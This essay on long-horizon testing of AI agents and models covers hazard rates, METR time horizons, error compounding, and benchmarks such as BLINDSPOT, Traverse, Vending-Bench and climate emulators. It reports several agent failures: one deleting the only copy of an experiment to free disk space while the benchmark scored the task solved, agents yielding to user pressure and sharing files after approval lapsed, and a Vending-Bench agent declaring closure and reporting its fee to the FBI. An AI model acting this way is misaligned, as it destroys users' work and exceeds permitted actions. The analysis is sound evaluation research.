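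This problem affects a debate about METR's time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures how long tasks take skilled people. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the hazard is constant per minute of human working time. The time horizon would then be a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 80 percent of 20-minute tasks. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

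Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve like METR's can't establish that the hazard falls within a task. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the same declining curve can come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Repeated runs of each task can help show whether the hazard is constant or rises during the task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If it rises, the two-hour task is harder because its second hour is riskier than its first. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with a clearly falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the analysis included only tasks that people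 had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

These results depend on the assumptions that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. Long tasks may be harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests, without failure becoming more likely towards the end. Testers could check this by running the same task at several lengths.

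### A reserve that runs out

A shrinking reserve can make the hazard rise. A company with $12 million that loses $400,000 a month will run out of money in month 30. Until then it can serve its customers and pay its bills, so a test that records only whether it is still operating will give it a perfect score for 29 months. If the losses vary, some companies will fail earlier and others later, but few will fail in the first year.

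The tester can predict this failure by recording the reserve as well as the outcome. After 12 months the company has $7.2 million left, enough for another 18 months at the same rate. The tester can also start some runs with $3 million, so that the company fails within an eight-month test. The borrowers' savings in the earlier loan example were also a reserve of this kind, and so was the cash held by the EnterpriseArena companies that failed around months 40 to 60.

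Software agents have reserves too, such as disk space and the amount of text they can consider at once. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. To make room, it deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. This destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark missed the loss and scored the task as solved. A tester could have provoked the same situation early by starting the agent on a nearly full disk.

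### A regime that arrives later

A weakness can be present from the start but do no harm until conditions change, such as when a recession begins. Suppose a recession has a 1.5 percent chance of starting in any month, and a loan model always fails when one starts. Across many possible histories, the model's hazard is a constant 1.5 percent per month, so its failure is a case of exposure even if it comes years after release.

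When every run replays a single recorded history, all the runs reach the recession in the same month, so the same weakness produces a different survival curve, one that stays flat and then drops sharply. As with EnterpriseArena, the tester can move the recession earlier or later in some runs. If the model fails equally badly each time, short tests with an early recession are enough. If it fails worse when the recession comes later, the age of the run is adding to the recession's effect, and the tester needs long tests too.

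Conditions can also change within a short task. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work with files, payments and other office systems while a second language model plays the user. In some scenarios, a manager's approval to share a confidential file lapses during the run. The agent is allowed to share the file before the approval lapses but not afterward, even if the user asks in the same words. Of the five groups of tests, the one that includes such permission changes produced the fewest unsafe actions for all 13 models, ranging from 1 percent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53 percent for Mistral Large 3. Because this group mixes several problems, the figures don't show how often lapsed approvals alone cause failures.

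### Sixteen unsafe runs

BLINDSPOT contains more than 2,500 runs, averaging 14.7 turns. For 16 runs that ended in an unsafe action, Asif and colleagues plot when the action occurred. None failed in the first four turns. Three had failed by turn 5, eight by turn 11, 13 by turn 13 and all 16 by turn 19. Asif and colleagues conclude that testing only the first few responses would miss many failures.

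Sixteen runs are too few for a precise estimate. If 17 percent of all unsafe runs failed within four turns, a sample of 16 would still include no such early failures about one time in twenty. The share that fails by turn 11 could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. The plot also can't show whether the risk was rising, because it covers only runs that failed, and calculating a hazard requires the number of runs still safe at each turn.

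The benchmark's other results show that some failures occur early. Asif and colleagues also ran the tests with a limit on the number of turns. The table gives, for five of the models, the percentage of adversarial runs that ended in an unsafe action.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
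| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

Longer runs produced more failures for every model, but this would happen even if the risk of failure per turn stayed constant or fell. If we read the row for Mistral Large 3 as a survival curve, the risk for runs that haven't already failed is 18 percent in the first turn, about 7 percent per turn in the next three and 5 percent per turn in the four after that. It falls perhaps because the runs that are easiest to derail fail first.

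The design of the tests also delays some failures. In one type of script, the simulated user begins with only legitimate requests, then applies pressure, and makes the forbidden request later. If the agent gives in as soon as it receives that request in turn 11, it fails late in the run only because the request came late. In a run limited to one turn, the user may have to make the request immediately, so the columns of the table may not describe the same sequence of events.

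A better sign of delay is that some agents refused a forbidden request and later complied. This happened in 5 percent of the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had first refused, and in 60 percent for Mistral Large 3. The cause may still be exposure, since a user who keeps asking gives the agent more chances to comply. If agents do become more likely to comply as a run continues, a fifth request should succeed more often than a second among agents that have refused every earlier one.

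Repeating whole runs also adds exposure. GPT-4o failed in 23 percent of the test configurations when Asif and colleagues ran each one once, and failed at least once in 51 percent when they ran each ten times. If every configuration had carried the same 23 percent risk, the second figure would have been 93 percent. Some configurations must therefore be much riskier than others, and this kind of mixture makes a pooled hazard fall.

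### Finding the first mistake

An early mistake can also stay hidden because the later steps look normal. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

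The resulting benchmark, Traverse, has 1,423 runs. Rahman and colleagues describe them as 20 to 200 steps long, but some are much shorter. The median software or terminal run with a mistake has 23 or 24 steps. In software runs, the first mistake came at step 18 on average, about ten steps before the end. In terminal runs, it came at step 12 on average, and the agent continued for about 22 more steps.

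Across the full collection, agents failed the task in 69.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake. Software agents recovered and solved the task in 72 percent of such runs, compared with 19 percent for terminal agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from failing software tests, which reveal mistakes the agent missed.

In about 84 percent of the failed software and terminal runs, the annotators labelled the last step correct. This figure overstates how often a mistake is concealed, because it includes runs that went wrong gradually, which normally end on a correct step. The annotators found no single first mistake in these runs, which made up about 43 percent of all failed runs. Without them, the share is still roughly 70 percent, so a tester who checks only the final steps will usually miss the cause.

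Automatic judges don't solve the problem yet. Rahman and colleagues gave six language models the complete runs and asked for the number of the first wrong step. The table shows how often the best and worst judges named the exact step in runs that contained a mistake.

| Type of task | Average steps | Best judge (%) | Worst judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 28 | 26.8 | 7.2 |
| Terminal work | 35 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
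| Biological data analysis | 12 | 63.2 | 36.8 |

A random guess in a 28-step run would be right less than 4 percent of the time, so the best judges have some skill. They also often come close. GPT-5.5, for example, was within three steps of the mistake in about half of the software and terminal runs. That may be close enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps, but not for a program that has to undo one specific action.

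The higher scores on biological data should be treated with caution because only 38 of those runs contain a mistake. The annotators could also see a language model's suggestions while they worked, which may have moved their labels closer to the judges' answers. The preprint attributes the lower scores on the other tasks to the length of the runs, but it has a placeholder instead of the figure that should support this claim. The type of task could also explain the lower scores.

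Rahman and colleagues say that judges can tell whether a run contains a mistake much more easily than they can locate it. They cite F1 scores, which combine the share of flawed runs a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The best judges scored 70 percent on software and 88 percent on terminal work, but so many runs contain mistakes that flagging every run would score 68 and 86 percent. GPT-5.5 caught 98 percent of the flawed terminal runs, but the reported figures imply that it also flagged about 80 percent of the sound ones.

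A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs located mistakes better than the large judges did. Using it to choose among several attempts at each task raised the success rate on 89 terminal tasks from 81.8 to 90.2 percent, a gain of seven or eight tasks. In that experiment, the model scored runs that had already finished. To prevent harm, it would have to detect a mistake while the agent is still working, without seeing the later steps.

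## Errors that build on one another

In a compounding failure, earlier errors make later errors larger or more likely. Suppose a bookkeeping agent records a $10,000 payment twice in January, then overestimates February's costs because it relies on the inflated total. Another agent might enter one payment in a hundred wrongly all year, with no mistake affecting any other. Its errors also accumulate, but they are independent, so a tester can estimate their rate from many short runs. Short runs that start from correct books can't reveal how the first agent's January error affects its later work.

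### The per-step calculation

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance of t correct steps in a row is p^t. At 99 percent per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 0.99^100, or 37 percent, of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the task length H at which the agent succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

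H, the number of steps a system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, is 69 at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 percent. This improvement of less than one percentage point might barely show up in a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

The 37 percent figure comes from a calculation that assumes accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that any single error fails the task. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration. People often read the figure as a case of compounding errors, but errors can't compound under these assumptions, because the first one fails the task and later steps make no difference.

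Other assumptions give very different success rates. Suppose errors still average 1 percent per step, but they all fall on one tenth of the tasks, where the rate is 10 percent. Then 90 percent of the 100-step tasks succeed. Or suppose the errors are independent, but a task can still succeed with up to three of them, as might be the case for a batch of 100 draft entries that someone reviews later. Then the success rate is 98 percent.

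### Repair

Agents can also correct their mistakes. Say that sound work becomes faulty with a probability of 1 percent per step, and that the agent repairs faulty work with a probability of 20 percent per step. The chance f that the work is faulty after step t is

f(t) = 0.8 × f(t−1) + 0.01 × (1 − f(t−1))

Suppose work starts out sound, and each step has a 1 percent chance of making sound work faulty and a 20 percent chance of repairing faulty work. The chance that the work is faulty reaches 4.3 percent after 10 steps and levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or 4.8 percent, by 100 steps. It is still 4.8 percent after 1,000. Without repair, the work would have a 63 percent chance of being faulty after 100 steps and would almost certainly be faulty after 1,000.

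The chance of a fault at some point in the 100 steps is still 63 percent. Repair therefore helps most when only the final state counts, as with a program that nobody uses until it is finished. It doesn't help if the fault is a payment to the wrong account or the deletion of the only copy of a file.

The repair rate depends on how the agent finds out about its mistakes. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, software agents usually recovered, probably because failing tests exposed the errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that language models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they review it without outside evidence. If the repair rate in the example were 2 percent instead of 20, a third of the work would be faulty in the long run. A tester can measure the rate directly by planting a fault in sound work and counting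 the steps until the agent removes it.

### Growth from period to period

Errors also differ in size, and a simple equation describes how their size changes:

e(t) = g × e(t−1) + u

Here e(t) is the error after period t, u is the new error each period adds, and g is the factor by which the old error grows or shrinks. The table starts from zero error and adds one unit per period.

| Periods | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
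|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.7 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 4.7 | 12 | 21.4 |
| 24 | 5.0 | 24 | 88.5 |
| 48 | 5.0 | 48 | 960 |

If g is below 1, the error approaches u / (1 − g), which is 5u for g = 0.8. The repair example follows the same equation, with g = 0.79 and u = 0.01. If g is 1, old errors stay the same size and new ones add to them. If g is above 1, the old errors also grow, and the total increases without limit.

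After six periods, noisy measurements could easily hide the difference between the three systems. A tester can find g sooner by running the system twice under the same conditions and planting an error of known size in one run. After 12 periods, the planted error will have shrunk to 7 percent of its original size if g is 0.8, stayed the same if g is 1, or roughly tripled if g is 1.1. If the system behaves randomly, the tester needs many such pairs of runs.

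In practice, g is unlikely to stay constant. A large error may be easier to notice, which lowers g, or it may push the system into conditions that were absent from its training, which raises g.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed how unfamiliar conditions make errors grow. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert, such as learning to steer a car from recordings of a human driver. Developers usually treat this as an ordinary prediction problem, in which each recorded situation is a separate example. But once the system is driving, its own actions affect what it sees next. A good driver rarely strays to the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back.

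Let ε be the chance that the system makes a mistake in a situation the expert would meet, and T the number of steps. If a mistake affected only its own step, the system would make εT mistakes on average. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the system into unfamiliar situations and it gets every remaining step wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the calculation for this case. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and leads to T − t + 1 mistakes, including the first. Summed over all t, the expected number of mistakes is at most εT², and it can't exceed T.

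With ε at 0.1 percent, the system makes an average of 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps if mistakes don't affect later steps, and 4.9 in the worst case. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the lower figure to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the higher one, to 18.8.

The loss grows at most with the square of the horizon, and many systems will do better. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes a remedy in which developers let the system act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and train it again with those answers. After several rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the horizon T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that even this method can't improve on plain copying in the worst case, where no action leads back from a mistake and the expert's advice is therefore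 of little use.

A low error rate on recordings of an expert therefore guarantees little about how the system will perform over a long run. The tester has to let the system act, so that the test includes the situations the system's own mistakes produce.

### Feedback through the world

A system can also change the people or markets it makes predictions about. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for this effect. Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. The actual default rate is 8 percent plus half the predicted rate. If the first model predicts 8 percent, 12 percent of borrowers default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 12 percent, and 14 percent default. The next three rounds of retraining lead to default rates of 15, 15.5 and 15.75 percent,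 and the rate approaches 16 percent.

The predictions are correct at 16 percent, so a test on the latest data will show no error, but the bank's own predictions cause half of the defaults. This loop settles because g is only 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if the model's effect on the data is weak enough, though not necessarily on the best model available.

Feedback can also change the effects of a rule that looks fair at first. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose borrowers gain credit score points if they repay and lose points if they default. The paper studies two common fairness rules for lending to two groups. One requires equal approval rates overall, and the other requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. Depending on the circumstances, either rule could raise or lower the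 worse-off group's average score after a single round of lending.

In an invented example, a bank approves the same share of applicants from groups A and B, then keeps lending to the same people over several rounds. Of the approved borrowers, 70 percent repay in group A and 60 percent in group B. A repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default removes 150, so a group's average score rises only if more than two thirds of its borrowers repay. In the first round, borrowers in A gain an average of 7.5 points and those in B lose 15. Every 10 points a group gains or loses on average moves its repayment rate in the next round by one percentage point in the same direction.

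| Round | Repaid in A (%) | Repaid in B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 71.7 | 56.7 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 72.8 | 54.4 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 74.2 | 51.7 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 75.9 | 48.3 | 27.6 |

The gap grows by 22.5 percent each round. Approval rates stay equal, so a tester who checks only approvals will pass the rule every time. A replay test would also miss the problem, because it uses a fixed record. A real gap would eventually stop growing, for instance when the bank stopped lending to people who kept defaulting.

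*Fairness Is Not Static*, a 2020 simulation study by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, compared two banks over many rounds of lending. One only maximised profit, while the other also had to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. The second bank gave the worse-off group more loans, but the additional defaults widened the gap in credit scores between the groups. Which bank treated the worse-off group better depends on whether loans or scores matter more.

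### Models misled by their own errors

Language models read their own earlier output as they work, which gives errors another way to spread. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A falling score therefore means the model made new mistakes more often.

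Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

To test whether the growing length of the text explained this decline, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to vary how many were wrong. With a history of only correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong answers into the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct history but still did worse when the history contained errors.

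Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for correct results makes these models less likely to continue a text in the way it began. Another possible reason is that the models' earlier reasoning is no longer in their input. Removing the earlier turns also helped the models without written reasoning, while asking them to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

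Reasoning models could also do far more in one turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. By the per-step formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. However, among reasoning models, the researchers tested only the Qwen3 family with wrong histories, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work people give agents.

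### A year of bookkeeping

Each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances, so bookkeeping errors can easily carry forward. In 2025 Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, released AccountingBench, which gives language models a year of financial data from a real software company and compares their books with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's after the first month but were later off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars.

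The two percentages alone don't show that errors compounded, because a balance is a running total and an uncorrected mistake stays in it. If every month added a fresh error of 1 percent, the total error after a year would be 12 percent with g = 1, and a g of 1.04 would bring it to 15 percent. If each month added only half a percent, g would have to be about 1.16 to reach 15 percent.

The description of the runs in Public Accountant is better evidence. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, and then struggled to correct the entries. Once the books contained errors, the models gave up trying to fix them and introduced more.

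Newer models still make many bookkeeping errors. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Every task is set in a company at a single month-end, so the results give some idea of u, the new error in each period, but none of g.

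To estimate g, a tester could have an agent close the books for several months in a row, once working from its own earlier books and once from books that an accountant corrects after every month. The difference in errors between the two runs would show how much of the later error comes from the earlier months.

### One misunderstanding in a vending business

In some runs, a single error leads to a complete breakdown. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in at least one run it sold nothing.

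The failures usually began with a misunderstanding about a delivery. The agent assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of the date in the supplier's email, but they came later that day, so its attempt to stock the machine failed. Checking again would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began typing out its commands as ordinary text, so it carried out no action for about 1,300 messages.

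A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped doing useful work for hundreds of messages, then noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson conclude that full memories don't explain the breakdowns. They found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. The evidence is weak because the correlation comes from nine model averages and depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 and whose memory filled up on day 111. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81.

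The higher figure doesn't show that full memories cause failure either. An agent that sends few messages per simulated day takes longer both to fill its memory and to reach the limit of 2,000 messages, so the two dates would tend to be correlated anyway. The gaps between them are more informative. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled.

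These models are now old. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that Vending-Bench 2, a later test, covers a simulated year. Newer models can still go badly wrong after one false belief, as Kimi K2.6 did when it gave up on its shop in MerchantBench.

### Gradual or sudden

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines where agents break down by lengthening tasks in stages, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A task's length is defined as the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't count towards it.

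As the number of subtasks rose, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell little at first, then dropped sharply to almost zero. The drop came at a very low number of subtasks on websites and at a higher number in operating systems and databases. If errors were independent, the largest losses would come first instead. For example, an agent with an 80 percent chance of success on each subtask would succeed 80, 64, 51, 41 and 33 percent of the time on tasks with one to five subtasks.

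A curve that starts almost flat and then drops suggests that each further subtask hurts performance more than the one before. Earlier errors could be the reason. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a database table wrongly includes deleted records, which distort every analysis that uses the table. But longer tasks may also contain harder subtasks or exceed what the agent can remember. A tester could separate these explanations by correcting the agent's intermediate results partway through the task, much as Sinha and colleagues corrected the models' earlier answers.

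Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. Its labels closely matched one human annotator's on a sample of 40 failed runs. Two human annotators agreed with each other less closely, so the boundaries between the causes are somewhat uncertain.

Average scores can also make sudden breakdowns look gradual. If 100 agents work perfectly until they collapse, and one collapses on each day from day 1 to day 100, their average score falls in a straight line. The sudden collapses are visible only in the individual trajectories. Whether agents fail suddenly or gradually affects how a company should supervise them in use. A monthly comparison with independent books can catch a slow drift in the accounts, but an agent that breaks down within a day could do damage for up to a month before the next check.

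## Parallel shifts, smooth shifts and real ones

Testers often impose changes that are simpler than real ones. A parallel shift moves every case, group or variable by the same amount, as when a bank's test lowers every applicant's income by $10,000. A smooth shift moves in small steps in one direction, as when unemployment rises by half a point every year. A shift can have either property without the other. Both are easy to specify, but a test that uses either can miss a failure, and sometimes simple algebra shows beforehand that the system must pass.

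### The same cut for everyone

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants and accepts the top 100. The score is the applicant's income in thousands of dollars plus twice their years in their current job. A hotel manager who earns $60,000 after 5 years scores 70 and takes the last of the 100 places. A nurse who earns $52,000 after 6 years scores 64 and just misses out.

The tester imitates a recession by lowering every income by $10,000. Every score falls by 10, leaving the manager at 60 and the nurse at 54, so the bank accepts the same 100 people. In general, if the score is w × income + r, where r is everything else, a cut of d lowers every score by w × d and leaves the difference between any two applicants' scores unchanged. A test of whether the selection stays stable is therefore guaranteed to pass, however large the cut. But if only hotel workers lose $10,000, the manager's score falls to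 60, below the nurse's 64, and the nurse gets the loan.

The decision rule matters too. If the bank accepted everyone who scored at least 65, the uniform cut would exclude the manager, and the tester would see approvals fall. Whether a cut is parallel also depends on the scale on which the model measures income. A 10 percent pay cut isn't parallel in dollars, because higher earners lose more, but it is parallel for a model that uses the logarithm of income. Even if the bank selects the same 100 people, it can lose money, because they now have less to repay with. The tester will notice this loss only if the scenario changes repayment as well as income.

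### The same rise, spread out or all at once

Suppose the bank forecasts each year's default rate as the average of the last three years. If the rate keeps rising by one point a year, that average equals the rate two years earlier, so the forecast is always 2 points too low. If the rate instead jumps by 6 points and stays there, the forecast is 6 points too low in the first year, 4 in the second, 2 in the third, and correct from the fourth on. The table compares the jump with a rise of one point a year for six years, both after a long steady period.

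| Forecast error in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 1 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Single jump | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total change is the same in both rows, but the worst error is three times as large after the jump. The errors in each row add up to 12 because each point of increase causes an error of one point in its first year, two thirds in the next and one third in the year after, whether it comes alone or with five others. The average error over the nine years is therefore the same, and a tester who reported only the average would conclude that the speed of the change makes no difference. But a bank whose reserves cover an error of 3 points would get through the gradual rise and run short in the first year of the jump.

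This forecast does even worse when a jump reverses. If the rate jumps by 6 points and returns to its old level two years later, the forecast is too low by 6 and 4 points in the first two years, then too high by 4, 4 and 2 points in the next three. Those errors add up to 20 points. A model that the bank retrains every year on the previous three years of loans would lag in a similar way. Replay tests built on gradual drops, such as Wild-Time, do little to show how a model handles jumps.

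### When short and long interest rates part

A bank that borrows for three months and lends for ten years depends on two interest rates that don't always move together. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, therefore prescribes six interest rate shocks (*Recalibration of shocks in the interest rate risk in the banking book*, 2024). Two are parallel, with rates at all maturities rising or falling by the same amount. Two others raise or lower short-term rates more than long-term ones. The last two are the "steepener", in which short-term rates fall and long-term rates rise, and the "flattener", in which the reverse happens.

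For the steepener, the change in the rate at a maturity of t years is

−0.65 × S × e^(−t/4) + 0.9 × L × (1 − e^(−t/4))

where S and L are the sizes of the short-rate and long-rate shocks for the currency. For the euro, S is 3.5 percentage points and L is 2. Three-month rates therefore fall by about 2.03 points, and ten-year rates rise by about 1.47.

A hypothetical bank gains €10 million for every percentage point that three-month rates rise and loses €10 million for every point that ten-year rates rise. The parallel shocks for the euro move all rates up or down by 2.25 points, so the gain and the loss cancel and the bank appears to have no interest-rate risk. In the steepener, short-term rates fall and long-term rates rise, so the bank loses on both positions, about €35 million in total. Banks have to apply all six shocks when they test the value of their loans and deposits, but only the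 two parallel ones when they test their interest income.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has also had to correct the sizes of the shocks. Its old method set the parallel shock at 60 percent of a currency's average interest rate from 2000 to 2015, subject to a minimum and a maximum. Swiss franc rates had averaged 1.83 percent, which gave a shock of 1.1 points, rounded to 1. Currencies with low rates therefore had small shocks, although rates can rise a long way from a low starting point. The committee revised the method because it worked badly when rates were close to zero, which Investment Executive's *Basel Committee tweaks rate shock rules* connects with the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the pandemic. The new method uses actual rate changes over six-month periods between 2000 and 2023, and bases the shock on a value that only one period in a thousand exceeded. The parallel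 shock for the franc rose to 1.75 points, and the long-rate shock for the euro rose from 1 point to 2.

That threshold rests on less evidence than it seems to. The 24 years contain about 6,000 overlapping six-month periods, so only about six exceed the threshold, and those six may all come from the same few weeks. The shocks also happen all at once and don't reverse. They account for different changes at different maturities, but not for the order in which things happen.

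### Warming the whole ocean

Climate modellers run a similar pair of experiments to see how the simulated atmosphere responds to a warmer ocean. In one, they raise the ocean surface temperature by 4°C everywhere. In the other, they warm some regions more than others. The pattern of warming matters even when the average temperature is the same. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (2025) explains that warming in the eastern Pacific tends to amplify further warming, while warming in the western Pacific has a stabilising effect.

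These experiments have become a test for AI climate emulators, which learn to imitate the climate from data and run roughly 100 times faster than models built from physical equations. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight emulators from six groups. With small variations, the groups trained them on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2014 and ran them from late 1978 to the end of 2024. The only inputs that followed the historical record were sea surface temperature and sea ice. The groups repeated these 46-year runs with the whole ocean 2°C or 4°C warmer.

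Most of the emulators had smaller errors on the historical climate than the physics-based model that Henn and colleagues used for comparison, but the emulators' results differed widely in the warmer climates. The table leaves out one emulator that shares its core with NeuralGCM-HRD.

| Emulators | Actual warming, 2015–2024 | Response to a uniformly warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Captured better | Air warms with the ocean, and more over land |
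| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Captured better | Air warms, but without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

Nobody has observed an ocean that is 4°C warmer everywhere, so the emulators' results can't be checked against observations. But physics-based models and theory both predict that land will warm more than the ocean, and cooling is implausible. The three emulators that cooled the land had also warmed too little over the ten held-out years, 2015 to 2024, so there was already some sign of the problem in that test. The two ArchesWeather models went wrong only in the warmer runs, so their errors did not show up in the held-out years.

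The shift was also less uniform than it looks. An emulator needs a number in every square of its map, including land squares, which have no sea surface temperature. Some groups filled these squares with a constant and didn't raise it in the warmer runs, so only the ocean values warmed. Henn and colleagues considered this as a cause of the failures, but it doesn't explain all the results. ArchesWeather used a constant and still warmed the land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 didn't use one and cooled it.

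AIMIP specified only uniform warming. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, instead warmed the ocean one patch at a time in another version of ACE and recorded the change in the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. The resulting map of sensitive regions agreed with physical understanding, but the emulator probably underestimates the response to the warming that has already occurred.

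### Gradual and abrupt carbon dioxide

Part of the trouble is that some causes rise together. Ocean temperature and carbon dioxide were correlated in the training data for earlier versions of ACE, so the emulators had little chance to learn their separate effects. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that separated the two. When the ocean warmed as it really did but carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level, one version warmed the near-surface air by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020, far too little. It had learned to link most of the warming to carbon dioxide, although in this experiment the ocean should have driven it.

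A model can also use a smoothly rising input to tell the date. AIMIP withheld carbon dioxide from all its emulators for this reason, since a model could otherwise learn the dates of particular events, such as major El Niños.

Another version, ACE2-SOM, shows how much the speed of a change can matter. Its developers trained it on stable climates with one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide, and coupled it to a simple ocean model. When carbon dioxide quadrupled over 70 years, rising by 2 percent a year, the emulator tracked its physics-based reference model reasonably well. It failed when carbon dioxide quadrupled overnight. The lower atmosphere reached the state of a fully adjusted climate within about 90 days, although the ocean had hardly begun to warm, and rainfall decreased about ten times as much as it should have. The slow rise kept the climate close to balance throughout,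 so the emulator could track the reference model without having learned how long the climate takes to adjust.

Clark and colleagues then added training simulations in which the ocean warmed steadily while carbon dioxide changed at random every 30 days. With these data, their new emulator reproduced the reference model's response to a 4°C warmer ocean with a typical error of 0.22°C, and it also handled the sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The reference model has errors of its own, so matching it is not evidence that the emulator forecasts the real climate correctly.

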